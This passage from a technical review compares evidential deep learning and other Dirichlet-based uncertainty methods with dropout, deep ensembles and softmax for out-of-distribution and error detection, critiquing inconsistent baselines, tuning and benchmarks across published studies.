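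Charpentier and colleagues describe the single network as on par with the best competing single-pass methods. It ranked first among these methods on 12 of 30 classification measures and in the top two on 25.

### Later versions of EDL

*Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) introduces I-EDL, which multiplies each class's squared error in EDL's loss by the trigamma function of that class's α. This factor is 1.64 when α is 1 (no evidence) and 0.11 when α is 10 (nine units of evidence), so the same error counts about sixteen times as much in the first case. Another term discourages excessive evidence. Like EDL, I-EDL needs no OOD data.

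The method was compared with EDL, dropout, both Prior Networks (trained on noise) and the Posterior Network. Plain softmax and ensembles were left out on the grounds that only Dirichlet methods can tell different kinds of uncertainty apart. That reason is questionable because ensembles can in principle do this too, and even a method that can't might still detect out-of-distribution inputs.

These are the AUPRs for maximum probability, again with ID inputs as positives. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes.

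| Trained on | OOD test data | Dropout | Posterior Network | EDL | I-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | KMNIST | 94.0% | 95.8% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 96.6% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 51.4% | 80.2% | 78.9% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 45.6% | 82.0% | 84.3% | 85.4% |

I-EDL was the best method on all four pairs, but some of its leads were small. On SVHN it scored 4 points higher than EDL, but that gap is not very reliable because the standard deviation over five runs was 2.4 points for I-EDL and 3.5 for EDL.

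For the first three pairs, the results for dropout, the Prior Networks and the Posterior Network are copied from the 2020 paper by Charpentier and colleagues. Comparing them with the new runs is fair only if the new runs kept the same mix of ID and OOD test images, because AUPR depends on the share of positives. The 2020 paper also includes ensemble results for both MNIST pairs, but these were not copied. The ensemble's 97.1% on KMNIST would have ranked second, just ahead of EDL.

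The next revisions removed parts of EDL. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) explains that R-EDL, from the same year, relaxes two settings. One is the 1 that EDL adds to the evidence for each class, which R-EDL replaces with a tunable number. In the earlier example, with 40 units of evidence for one class out of ten, changing this number from 1 to 0.1 raises the predicted probability of that class from 82% to 98%. A network with a smaller constant can therefore fit its training labels with less evidence.

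R-EDL also drops the variance term from EDL's loss. That loss is an average squared error, which equals the squared error of the predicted probabilities plus the variance of the Dirichlet. More evidence shrinks the variance, so the variance term rewards the network for increasing the evidence on every training image.

*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) proposes Re-EDL, which also drops the penalty on evidence for wrong classes. This leaves little of the original loss except the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

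Papers from 2026 focus more on theory. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes the existing variants in terms of three choices: the strength of the prior, the strength of the evidence and the training objective. In this account, the weight on the KL penalty controls how strongly evidence accumulates, and so partly determines the network's uncertainty estimates.

*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (May 2026) derives the loss from variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian calculations. The method, VI-EDL, also has a new final layer that compares an input with a learned prototype of each class and helps keep evidence from growing too large. The paper reports that VI-EDL significantly outperforms the leading evidential methods on standard image datasets and medical ones. This result doesn't show how VI-EDL compares with a deep ensemble.

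The new theory behind VI-EDL also conflicts with the 2024 revisions, R-EDL and Re-EDL, which tune the constant added to the evidence. VI-EDL's derivation includes an upper bound on the model's error on new data, and this bound is lowest when the constant is exactly 1. Because it is only an upper bound, the constant that minimizes it may not work best in practice.

### Shared claims and conflicting baselines

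Together, the papers from 2018 to 2023 claim that one network can detect OOD inputs in a single pass better than Monte Carlo dropout, and about as well as a deep ensemble or better. The papers on EDL and the posterior networks also claim that this doesn't require OOD training data. The next table shows which other methods each OOD comparison included.

| Method and year | Softmax | Dropout | Ensemble | EDL | OOD data used to train the new method |
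|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL, 2018 | yes | yes | yes, size not given | – | no |
| Prior Network, 2018 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network, 2019 | no | no | 5 networks | no | yes |
| Posterior Network, 2020 | no | yes | 10 networks | no | no |
| Natural Posterior Network, 2021 | no | yes | 5 networks | no | no |
| I-EDL, 2023 | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Only the EDL paper compared its method with all three of softmax, dropout and an ensemble, and it reported no AUROC or AUPR. The papers published after 2018 did not include plain softmax in their out-of-distribution tests.

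The papers also disagree about the rivals they share. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

| Method | Source | Set-up | Metric and score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Malinin and Gales, 2018 | 92% accuracy | AUPR, maximum probability | 84.1% |
| Dropout | Charpentier and colleagues, 2020 | 83% accuracy | AUPR, maximum probability | 51.4% |
| Dropout | Charpentier and colleagues, 2021 | 88% accuracy | AUPR, entropy | 80.6% |
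| Reverse-KL Prior Network | Malinin and Gales, 2019 | trained with CIFAR-100 | AUROC, mutual information | 98.2% |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | Charpentier and colleagues, 2020 | trained with CIFAR-100 | AUPR, precision | 73.4% |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | Charpentier and colleagues, 2021 | trained with SVHN | AUPR, evidence | 99.9% |

Part of the disagreement over dropout comes from the metric. Malinin and Gales counted OOD images as positives, while the 2020 paper counted ID images, which made up only 32% of its test. But the 2020 paper's score of 51.4% for dropout with a larger network also looks too low. On the same test, dropout scored 72.9% with a smaller network that was only 72% accurate. The larger network was more accurate, so something probably went wrong in its training or tuning.

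The 51.4% dropout figure reappears in the I-EDL paper, where I-EDL's 83.3% leads it by 32 points. I-EDL's lead over the 80.6% from 2021 would be less than 3 points, although differences in the test sets make that comparison rough.

Dropout's result on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is just as odd, and it is not a copy. The I-EDL paper reports an AUPR of 45.6%, which is below chance if the test had as many ID as OOD images. Malinin and Gales reported 83.0% for dropout on the same pair in 2018. Their plain softmax network reached 84.3% with entropy as the uncertainty measure, the same as EDL's result in 2023. The two papers count different classes as positive, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives little reason to think EDL improves on softmax for this pair.

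The gap between the two Prior Network results, an AUROC of 98.2% and an AUPR of 73.4%, is too large for the choice of metric to explain. With about 10,000 ID images as positives and 26,000 OOD images, a ranking with an AUROC of 98.2% has an AUPR of at least about 80%, regardless of where its errors fall. Both networks trained with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, and the two scores, mutual information and precision, gave nearly identical results when Charpentier and colleagues compared them on MNIST. The remaining possible explanations are details of training, such as the weight on the OOD part of the loss.

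The 2020 paper that introduced Posterior Networks reports quite different results for the same method on this pair. With a small convolutional encoder, the network's precision has an AUPR of 72.8% in one table and 57.7% in another, which compares encoders without further tuning. That 15-point difference is larger than any lead I-EDL had over EDL.

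## Independent re-tests on far and near out-of-distribution images

Shen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training nine Dirichlet methods on the same networks and testing them on the same images. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-10, EDL and Belief Matching detected house numbers very well and photographs of other objects less well. Both methods did much worse when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100.

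### Which datasets count as far and near

The usual lists of far and near datasets come from OpenOOD, a benchmark that runs many detection methods under the same conditions. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defines a near dataset as one that differs from the training data only in its classes, while a far dataset also has an obviously different style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because all three contain photographs of specific objects. Its far datasets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures (images of surface patterns) and Places365 (photographs of scenes). For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are near and the far list stays the same. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses these lists.

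ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, so it is hard to say which images resemble them. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the OOD data for this dataset into near and far by how well existing detectors performed on it. Near OOD data is thus harder to detect on ImageNet by definition.

A third approach measures how often classifiers confuse the two datasets. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) takes this measure from a 2020 paper by Winkens and colleagues. The measure is the logarithm of the average probability that several classifiers give to a familiar class for unfamiliar images. The classifiers also need outputs for the unfamiliar classes, because otherwise the probabilities of the familiar classes would always sum to 1. A pair of datasets counts as far if the logarithm is below −6.5 (a probability of about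 0.15%) for every familiar class.

These conventions can conflict. For MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, the logarithm lies between −7.26 and −7.15, which makes the pair far, but the first version of OpenOOD lists it as near because the two datasets have similar backgrounds. The dataset names are therefore more informative than the label "near" or "far".

*OODformer* (2021) gives an example of why near OOD is hard. "Truck" is a CIFAR-10 class, while "pickup truck" is a CIFAR-100 class and therefore OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier recognizes trucks by features such as wheels and a cab, which a pickup also has. No training label depended on the difference between the two, so training did not push the network to learn it. A house number has few of these features, so it should be easier to detect as OOD.

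The difficulty also depends on the network's earlier training. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised the best AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 85% to 96% with a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger photo collection. The pretraining data probably included many of the supposedly unfamiliar objects, so this result isn't comparable with that of a network trained on CIFAR-100 alone.

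### How Shen and colleagues set up their test

The test included six methods that learn directly from labelled images: EDL, I-EDL, Belief Matching, the reverse-KL Prior Network, the Posterior Network and the Natural Posterior Network. The other three were distilled networks, which learn to copy the spread of many predictions:

- EnD² copied 100 separately trained networks.
- S2D, a method from 2022, copied 100 predictions from one network with dropout.
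- Bootstrap Distillation copied 100 networks, each trained on a different random 80% of the training images.

Shen and colleagues invented the bootstrap method, so the test is independent only for the other eight methods. They ran those eight with the recommended settings and used the official code where it existed.

All the methods used the same two standard image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, as base networks. In most cases the base network compressed each image to 6 numbers when training on CIFAR-10 and to 12 when training on CIFAR-100. A small network or a density model then turned these numbers into the α's. The Prior Network's OOD training images came from CIFAR-100 when the familiar data were CIFAR-10, and from TinyImageNet when the familiar data were CIFAR-100. All results are averages over five runs.

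Each test compared 10,000 familiar images with 10,000 from SVHN, Fashion-MNIST or TinyImageNet, after converting all images to the same size and number of colour channels. A fourth set contained corrupted versions of the familiar images. OOD images were the positives, and chance is 50% for both AUPR and AUROC. Fashion-MNIST isn't on OpenOOD's list for CIFAR-10, but its grey pictures of clothes differ in style from CIFAR photographs, so it would count as far by the same reasoning.

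The test did not include plain softmax, dropout or ordinary ensembles, so it can rank Dirichlet networks against each other but can't show whether any of them is better than these older methods.

### Results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data

The table gives two AUROCs in each cell, the first for mutual information and the second for differential entropy.

| Method | SVHN (far) | Fashion-MNIST (far) | TinyImageNet (near) |
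|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 96.2% / 96.5% | 90.3% / 90.3% | 86.3% / 86.9% |
| I-EDL | 91.3% / 93.7% | 86.9% / 88.1% | 86.1% / 86.6% |
| Belief Matching | 97.5% / 97.0% | 93.6% / 93.3% | 87.4% / 87.7% |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 72.6% / 77.6% | 79.8% / 82.7% | 74.0% / 77.4% |
| Posterior Network | 94.4% / 95.5% | 89.8% / 90.6% | 86.3% / 86.8% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 17.8% / 67.0% | 21.0% / 60.6% | 26.3% / 54.6% |
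| EnD² | 95.8% / 96.9% | 92.7% / 93.4% | 89.0% / 87.1% |
| S2D | 89.1% / 93.3% | 87.9% / 90.0% | 83.9% / 87.0% |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 97.2% / 97.8% | 94.4% / 94.3% | 89.6% / 87.6% |

Most of the methods did well on SVHN and clearly worse on TinyImageNet. With mutual information, EDL put 4% of the pairs in the wrong order on SVHN and 14% on TinyImageNet, while Belief Matching put 2.5% and 12.6% in the wrong order.

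Apart from two failures, the methods performed similarly on TinyImageNet. With differential entropy, seven of the nine had AUROC scores between 86.6% and 87.7%, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.1 points over five runs. EnD² and Bootstrap Distillation led by about two points with mutual information, but this lead disappeared with differential entropy. It also mostly disappeared when AUPR replaced AUROC: Belief Matching reached 85.3%, compared with 84.3% for EnD² and 85.6% for Bootstrap Distillation. Training 100 extra networks therefore brought little benefit for near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10.

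I-EDL's advantage over EDL did not reappear either. In its own paper, I-EDL's AUPR on SVHN was 4 points higher than EDL's, with maximum probability as the confidence score. In the re-test, it scored 5 points lower with mutual information, and the two were level on TinyImageNet. The re-test isn't an exact replication because it used different scores and metrics, but it gives little support for choosing the newer I-EDL over EDL.

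The Natural Posterior Network did much worse than guessing when the score was mutual information. On SVHN, the house number had lower mutual information than the familiar image in 82% of pairs. Differential entropy ranked 67% of pairs correctly. This could happen if the network gave unfamiliar images too much evidence but spread it across the classes. Suppose a familiar image gets 100 units of evidence, all for one of the ten classes, and a house number gets 200 units, 20 for each class. The mutual information is then lower for the house number (0.021 versus 0.035), which is the wrong order. The differential entropy is correctly higher for the house number (−22.9 versus −33.3), because differential entropy also reacts to how evenly the evidence is spread.

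The method's own paper reported a much better result, an AUPR of 77.8% on SVHN with the predicted evidence as the score. Its network was also more accurate, at 88% compared with 83% in the re-test, so poor training may partly explain the method's failure in the re-test.

Another weakness of the TinyImageNet results is that some of the images show objects that also occur in CIFAR. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images for this reason, but Shen and colleagues used all 10,000. If 12% of the OOD images were impossible to tell from familiar ones, EDL's 86.3% would correspond to about 91% on the rest. This probably overestimates the effect, but it shows how much a few wrongly chosen test images can matter. The ranking of the methods should change less, since they were all tested on the same images.

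### Results with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data

The cells again give the AUROC for mutual information first and for differential entropy second.

| Method | SVHN (far) | Fashion-MNIST (far) | TinyImageNet (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 68.7% / 68.2% | 74.8% / 74.4% | 73.7% / 73.5% |
| I-EDL | 71.3% / 71.5% | 71.0% / 69.6% | 74.8% / 75.4% |
| Belief Matching | 71.5% / 68.5% | 74.6% / 74.2% | 71.4% / 70.2% |
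| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 74.8% / 74.3% | 73.1% / 73.7% | 61.6% / 63.1% |
| Posterior Network | 75.9% / 79.4% | 70.8% / 74.7% | 64.4% / 72.0% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 56.4% / 64.7% | 41.6% / 47.0% | 43.5% / 49.6% |
| EnD² | 78.1% / 82.0% | 79.6% / 85.0% | 76.6% / 83.2% |
| S2D | 62.1% / 50.5% | 69.8% / 50.4% | 71.5% / 50.9% |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 77.9% / 85.6% | 83.3% / 86.8% | 78.2% / 84.1% |

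EDL's AUROC on SVHN fell from 96.2% in the CIFAR-10 test to 68.7%, so it put nearly a third of the pairs in the wrong order. SVHN's house numbers were also harder to detect than the near images from TinyImageNet for EDL and I-EDL, and also for S2D when it was scored by mutual information. OpenOOD sorts these datasets into near and far by what the pictures show, which need not match how hard they are for a particular network to detect.

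Some results were also unstable. Belief Matching had a standard deviation of 9.6 points on SVHN, so a single run could easily land near 62% or 81%.

EnD² and Bootstrap Distillation were the best methods on TinyImageNet. With differential entropy, they scored 83.2% and 84.1%, while the best of the six directly trained methods scored 75.4%. With mutual information, they led by only 2 to 3 points. Differential entropy is also affected by ambiguity, so some of the larger lead may come from better class probabilities rather than a better estimate of what the network doesn't know.

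S2D is also a distilled network, but it did not share this lead. Its three results for differential entropy were all between 50.4% and 50.9%, with almost no variation between runs, so something probably went wrong with the training or the score. The benefit seems to come from copying many separately trained networks. When Shen and colleagues increased the number of bootstrap networks from 5 to 100, the average AUROC rose, especially for CIFAR-100.

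The other methods probably did badly partly because the classifiers were weak. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100 was between 54% and 65%, and a network that can't recognize the familiar classes has little basis for rejecting unfamiliar ones. Compressing each image to 12 numbers may have made the hundred classes harder to separate. But accuracy doesn't explain everything. EDL was nearly as accurate as EnD² (62.9% compared with 65.0%), but its AUROC on TinyImageNet with differential entropy was almost 10 points lower.

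Other papers' results suggest that better detection was possible. *RankOOD* (2025) lists an average near-OOD AUROC of 80.3% for an ordinary softmax classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with its maximum probability as the score. None of the six directly trained Dirichlet networks reached that level on TinyImageNet. On far OOD data, *OODD* (2025) reports 93.6% for its own detector and 82.4% for the next best. These papers used different networks and test sets, so their figures are only a rough guide to what a CIFAR-100 user could expect.

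### Why density models and OOD training data did not help

Belief Matching has neither a density model nor OOD training data, but it was the best of the six directly trained methods on CIFAR-10.

These additions did help on toy data. Shen and colleagues trained four of the methods on 1,000 points from three clusters in a plane. Both posterior networks and the Prior Network distinguished the area around the clusters from the empty space beyond, but Belief Matching did not. Replacing the loss with a simple squared error on the logarithms of the α's made little difference to the toy results or to the average AUROC on images. The loss therefore can't explain why the additions helped on toy data but not on images.

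For the density models, the explanation is feature collapse. A Posterior Network measures density among the short vectors its encoder produces, and the encoder may have discarded the details that distinguish a house number from a truck. If the house number's vector lands among the truck vectors, where density is high, the network assigns it a lot of evidence even though it has measured the density correctly.

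Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network whose encoder reduced each image to two numbers, so that they could plot the results. Uncertainty was low around the CIFAR-10 images and high elsewhere, as intended, but images from SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and TinyImageNet fell in the same areas as the CIFAR-10 images.

Two numbers leave little room for detail, so this plot exaggerates the problem. The network in the main test used six numbers and still reached 94.4% on SVHN, so not all the house-number images can have landed among the familiar ones. Feature collapse is a good explanation for why the density model had no advantage over Belief Matching, but less so for the near-random results of the Natural Posterior Network. It may also help explain why density models did so well on tables of measurements in the first Posterior Network paper, since such data contain less detail for an encoder to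 discard.

The Prior Network's designers reported an AUROC of 98.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but the re-test measured 72.6%, although both used CIFAR-100 as the OOD training data. Shen and colleagues attribute such conflicts to batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread in the current batch of training images. They trained the Prior Network with VGG16 and ResNet18, with and without these layers, and detection was better without them. This may be because OOD images change the averages during training, while at test time the layer uses stored ones, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

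The CIFAR-100 version of the Prior Network scored only 61.6% on TinyImageNet, its lowest result on the three datasets, even though it had trained on TinyImageNet as its OOD data. Zhang and colleagues forbid this kind of overlap in their benchmark because it makes detection trivially easy. Shen and colleagues observed that the network's loss fluctuated strongly because the goals for familiar and OOD images conflicted. They chose which version of the network to keep by its accuracy on familiar images, which does not ensure good detection.

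The re-test shows that a competent team can follow the published method and get no benefit from OOD training data. This doesn't show that such data are useless, but it matters almost as much to someone choosing a method.

### More recent results

Papers from 2025 and 2026 add some figures, but mostly for methods they introduce themselves. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) trained evidential classifiers on only five images per CIFAR-100 class and tested them on SVHN. Changing how training regularizes the evidence raised the AUROC from 63.3% to 88.2%, with maximum probability as the score. The test covered only far-OOD images, but the large gain suggests that weak results on CIFAR-100 may come more from the training procedure than from the Dirichlet output.

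*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 models on both far and near out-of-distribution images. Its method, DIP-EDL, uses a density estimate to help set the evidence. On SVHN, the far dataset, DIP-EDL had an AUROC of 96.6%, compared with 96.3% for a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-100, the near dataset, the ensemble scored higher, with 90.7% to DIP-EDL's 90.0%. Both methods again did worse on the near dataset, and they differed by less than one percentage point on each dataset.

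*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) studies predictors that output a set of probability distributions instead of one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its credal ensemble reached 97.0% on SVHN, 91.7% on CIFAR-100 and 91.1% on TinyImageNet. In the 2024 re-test, EDL was within a point of this on SVHN, at 96.2%, and almost five points behind on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR objects left in that TinyImageNet test set could account for much of the gap.

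## Comparisons with ensembles, dropout and softmax under equal conditions

The re-test by Shen and colleagues ranked Dirichlet networks against each other but left out the older methods. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), trained EDL and the Posterior Network alongside softmax, dropout, a deep ensemble and fourteen other methods. On ImageNet, the two Dirichlet networks were the best at ranking their own errors, but they were less accurate. Dropout and the ensemble were better at detecting corrupted images.

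### A shared network and a shared tuning budget

For ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues started every method from the same pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and trained it for another 50 passes through the data. For CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide ResNet from scratch. The ensemble had five networks. They used an automatic search to try ten combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then ran the best settings with five random seeds. They tested 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, where one method was too unstable.

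Equal tuning still required different settings. EDL's penalty on evidence for wrong classes grows with the number of classes, and on ImageNet the original weight of 1 stopped the network from learning, so Mucsányi and colleagues had to lower the maximum weight to 0.001. Anyone who uses the original setting on a dataset with many classes could get a useless network and wrongly blame the method.

The search chose the settings with the best AUROC for detecting errors on validation images. As Jaeger and colleagues warned, making more errors that are easy to detect raises this AUROC, so the search may have selected less accurate versions of some methods. Mucsányi and colleagues also tried up to fourteen uncertainty scores for each method that outputs a distribution, and reported the best one for each task. They tried fewer scores for plain softmax, so a small lead over it is weak evidence that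 a method is better.

### Ranks on each task

The study used thirteen measures. Seven concern the classifier's own errors, including abstention and calibration, four compare the outputs with the labels that several people gave to the same image, one is accuracy, and one is an OOD test. The next table gives each method's rank on six of these measures, first on ImageNet (out of 18) and then on CIFAR-10 (out of 19).

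| Task | EDL | Posterior Network | Softmax | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors (AUROC) | 1 / 13 | 2 / 10 | 10 / 8 | 5 / 3 | 3 / 1 |
| Abstaining (accuracy averaged over coverage) | 11 / 16 | 13 / 14 | 6 / 11 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Probability of being correct (log score) | 1 / 18 | 7 / 10 | 15 / 11 | 5 / 2 | 4 / 1 |
| Matching human disagreement (rank correlation) | 1 / 8 | 2 / 17 | 12 / 11 | 6 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
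| Finding ambiguous images (AUROC) | 4 / 8 | 7 / 17 | 8 / 11 | 2 / 13 | 3 / 6 |
| Detecting mildly corrupted images (AUROC) | 11 / 17 | 13 / 18 | 15 / 12 | 4 / 16 | 3 / 4 |

EDL ranked first for error detection on ImageNet. Most methods scored within 1.4 points of softmax, and only EDL and the Posterior Network did considerably better. However, Mucsányi and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when they required similar accuracy from all methods.

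The abstention measure, like AURC, depends on both how well a method ranks its errors and how many it makes. Both Dirichlet networks did worse on it than softmax, although most methods were within 3 points of each other. A user who wants fewer wrong answers would have done slightly better with softmax than with either Dirichlet network, and better again with the ensemble.

Other ways of allowing for accuracy can give different results. Excess AURC, for example, subtracts the risk that a perfect ranking would have at the same accuracy. By this measure EDL was again first on ImageNet, but the Posterior Network dropped to ninth, two places below softmax.

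On CIFAR-10, neither Dirichlet network had an advantage in error detection. Most methods were within 2 points of softmax and the best reached an AUROC of 95%, so the exact ranks mean little. EDL's fall from first to 18th on the log score is harder to dismiss. This score measures how well the stated confidence estimates the chance of being right. EDL's predictions on CIFAR-10 were very uncertain, with an average entropy of about 0.80 nats against 0.12 for the ensemble, even though these networks classify the images very accurately.

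Rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally differ. Across all combinations of method and score, the rank correlation between the two datasets was 0.50 for error detection, 0.37 for OOD detection and 0.01 for matching human disagreement. Most of the papers that introduced Dirichlet networks tested them on CIFAR-10 or smaller images, so their method rankings are a poor guide to larger problems.

The Dirichlet networks also run faster than the ensemble and dropout. Softmax took 0.061 seconds to process one batch of ImageNet images, EDL 0.076, the Posterior Network 0.085, the ensemble 0.48 and dropout 2.1. EDL was therefore about six times as fast as the ensemble, although the exact times depend on the state of the machine.

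### Corrupted images as the OOD test

The OOD inputs in this study were ImageNet images with added noise, blur and similar damage. They made up half of the test images, and the rest were clean. Severity ranged from one to five, and at severity two, the main setting, the damage lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 27%. The test contains no unfamiliar classes, so it provides little evidence about whether a network would detect a new kind of object.

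These are the ranks among the 18 methods on ImageNet. The detectors in the last two rows measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images.

| Method | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 7 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Posterior Network | 14 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Softmax | 16 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Dropout | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ensemble | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
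| Mahalanobis | 1 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) | 10 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Dropout and the ensemble beat both Dirichlet networks at every severity. Every method's AUROC rose as the damage increased, but EDL's rose less than the others', so its rank fell, and at the highest severity it was below plain softmax. On CIFAR-10, EDL and the Posterior Network ranked 17th and 18th out of 19, behind softmax, at all five severities.

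EDL was poor at telling which images were corrupted, but it was still fairly good at telling which corrupted images it had misclassified. On ImageNet, EDL and the Posterior Network kept the top two places for error detection at every severity. On CIFAR-10, EDL rose from 13th on clean images to fifth on the most heavily corrupted ones, where softmax was 14th.

### Whether the two uncertainty estimates are distinct

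Mucsányi and colleagues also compared the aleatoric estimate (expected entropy) with the epistemic one (mutual information) for twelve methods that output or sample a distribution. If the two estimates measure different kinds of uncertainty, they should not rank the images in nearly the same order.

Each method's two uncertainty estimates ranked the inputs in nearly the same order. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between them was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods and highest for EDL. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. EDL's was 0.9993, so for practical purposes its two estimates differed only in scale.

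An example suggests how this can happen. Suppose a network with ten classes gives all its evidence to one class. With 10 units of evidence, the expected entropy is 1.49 nats and the mutual information is 0.19. With 100 units, they fall to 0.43 and 0.035, because both depend on the amount of evidence. They can move independently only if the network also learns to output a lot of evidence spread over several classes, as in the (10, 10, 10) example for an ambiguous image.

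Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer examples of ambiguous images, so a network's epistemic uncertainty about them should also be higher. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part by comparing each method's epistemic estimate with the disagreement among human labellers, and got correlations of at most 0.45, well below 0.78. They also found that two estimates, the entropy of a plain softmax network and the Mahalanobis distance, had a correlation of only 0.15.

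Another experiment varied the amount of training data on CIFAR-10, which should change only the epistemic estimate. When the training set grew from 10% of the images to all of them, EDL's average epistemic estimate fell by 72%, from 0.296 to 0.083 nats, but its aleatoric estimate also fell, by 58%, from 1.70 to 0.72 nats. The ensemble's estimates fell by 77% and 64%. Both methods therefore failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring Dirichlet networks to a softmax classifier.

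On ImageNet, the aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting corrupted images, although in theory the epistemic estimate should be used for this task. Mucsányi and colleagues advise tuning the choice of score for each task.

### Identifying particle jets

Jets are sprays of particles that form in high-energy collisions, and physicists use classifiers to work out which kind of particle started each one. Khot, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared EDL with dropout and an ensemble on three simulated jet datasets in *Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification*. All methods used the same small network. Dropout made ten passes and the ensemble had ten members, so both took ten times as long as EDL to make a prediction.

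The table shows how well each method detected its own errors. For EDL, it uses the version that Khot and colleagues judged the best compromise between accuracy and AUROC. The last column gives AUGRC, which is not in their paper but is calculated from their figures using the formula in the section on metrics. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
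| Top quarks (2 classes) | EDL | 93.7% | 90.4% | 0.8% |
| | Dropout | 93.3% | 88.7% | 0.9% |
| | Ensemble | 93.7% | 89.0% | 0.8% |
| JetNet (5 classes) | EDL | 80.1% | 81.4% | 4.9% |
| | Dropout | 79.7% | 74.3% | 6.2% |
| | Ensemble | 80.6% | 77.2% | 5.4% |
| JetClass (10 classes) | EDL | 79.2% | 84.2% | 4.8% |
| | Dropout | 79.3% | 74.5% | 6.3% |
| | Ensemble | 80.5% | 78.2% | 5.3% |

EDL was ahead on the two harder datasets even after allowing for its slightly lower accuracy. Khot and colleagues estimate that their accuracies and AUROCs are uncertain by about 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

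The choice of score is a more likely explanation. Khot and colleagues scored dropout and the ensemble only by the largest standard deviation of any class probability across predictions. They didn't try maximum probability or entropy, which usually suit error detection better, and they included no plain softmax baseline. Their EDL results show how much the score can matter. When they trained EDL on JetClass without its penalty, the same network had an AUROC of 60.2% with vacuity and 81.6% with the summed standard deviations of the Dirichlet. That 21-point gap is far larger than EDL's 6-point lead over the ensemble.

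The tuning was also unequal. Khot and colleagues tried up to eight versions of EDL on one dataset, with different weights and schedules for the penalty, but only one ensemble and one dropout model. A larger penalty generally raised the AUROC and lowered the accuracy. On JetNet, the version with the highest AUROC (84.3%) had an accuracy of only 77.6%, and its AUGRC was 5.2%, worse than the 4.9% of the version in the table.

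Khot and colleagues tested OOD detection by leaving some types of jet out of training and measuring how well each method detected them. The table gives the AUROCs, with vacuity as EDL's score.

| Jets left out of training | EDL, best version with the penalty | EDL without the penalty | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quark | 75.6% | 38.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| W and Z bosons | 70.1% | 82.4% | 71.7% | 74.1% |
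| Top quark, W and Z bosons | 71.4% | 38.6% | 69.3% | 74.1% |

The ensemble beat every version of EDL that used the penalty. The ensemble's accuracy and AUROC are identical in the last two tests, which may be a misprint. EDL without the penalty had the best result in the table, 82.4%, but also the two worst, both below chance. Khot and colleagues explain that its vacuities were all close to zero and noisy, so they don't recommend it.

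They also explain why the normal version struggled. Jets from quarks and gluons look very similar, and EDL gave many of them high vacuity even though it had trained on both. It also gave unseen jets high vacuity, so the two groups overlapped. Mucsányi and colleagues measured the same failure on photographs. Vacuity should separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, but it was high for both. This helps error detection, because the errors occur on ambiguous inputs, but it causes false alarms in OOD detection.

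As the training set grew, EDL's uncertainty stayed constant on the top-quark data, but its mutual information fell sharply on CIFAR-10. These results may not conflict, because the two experiments used different data and possibly different scores.

### Other benchmarks with an evidential baseline

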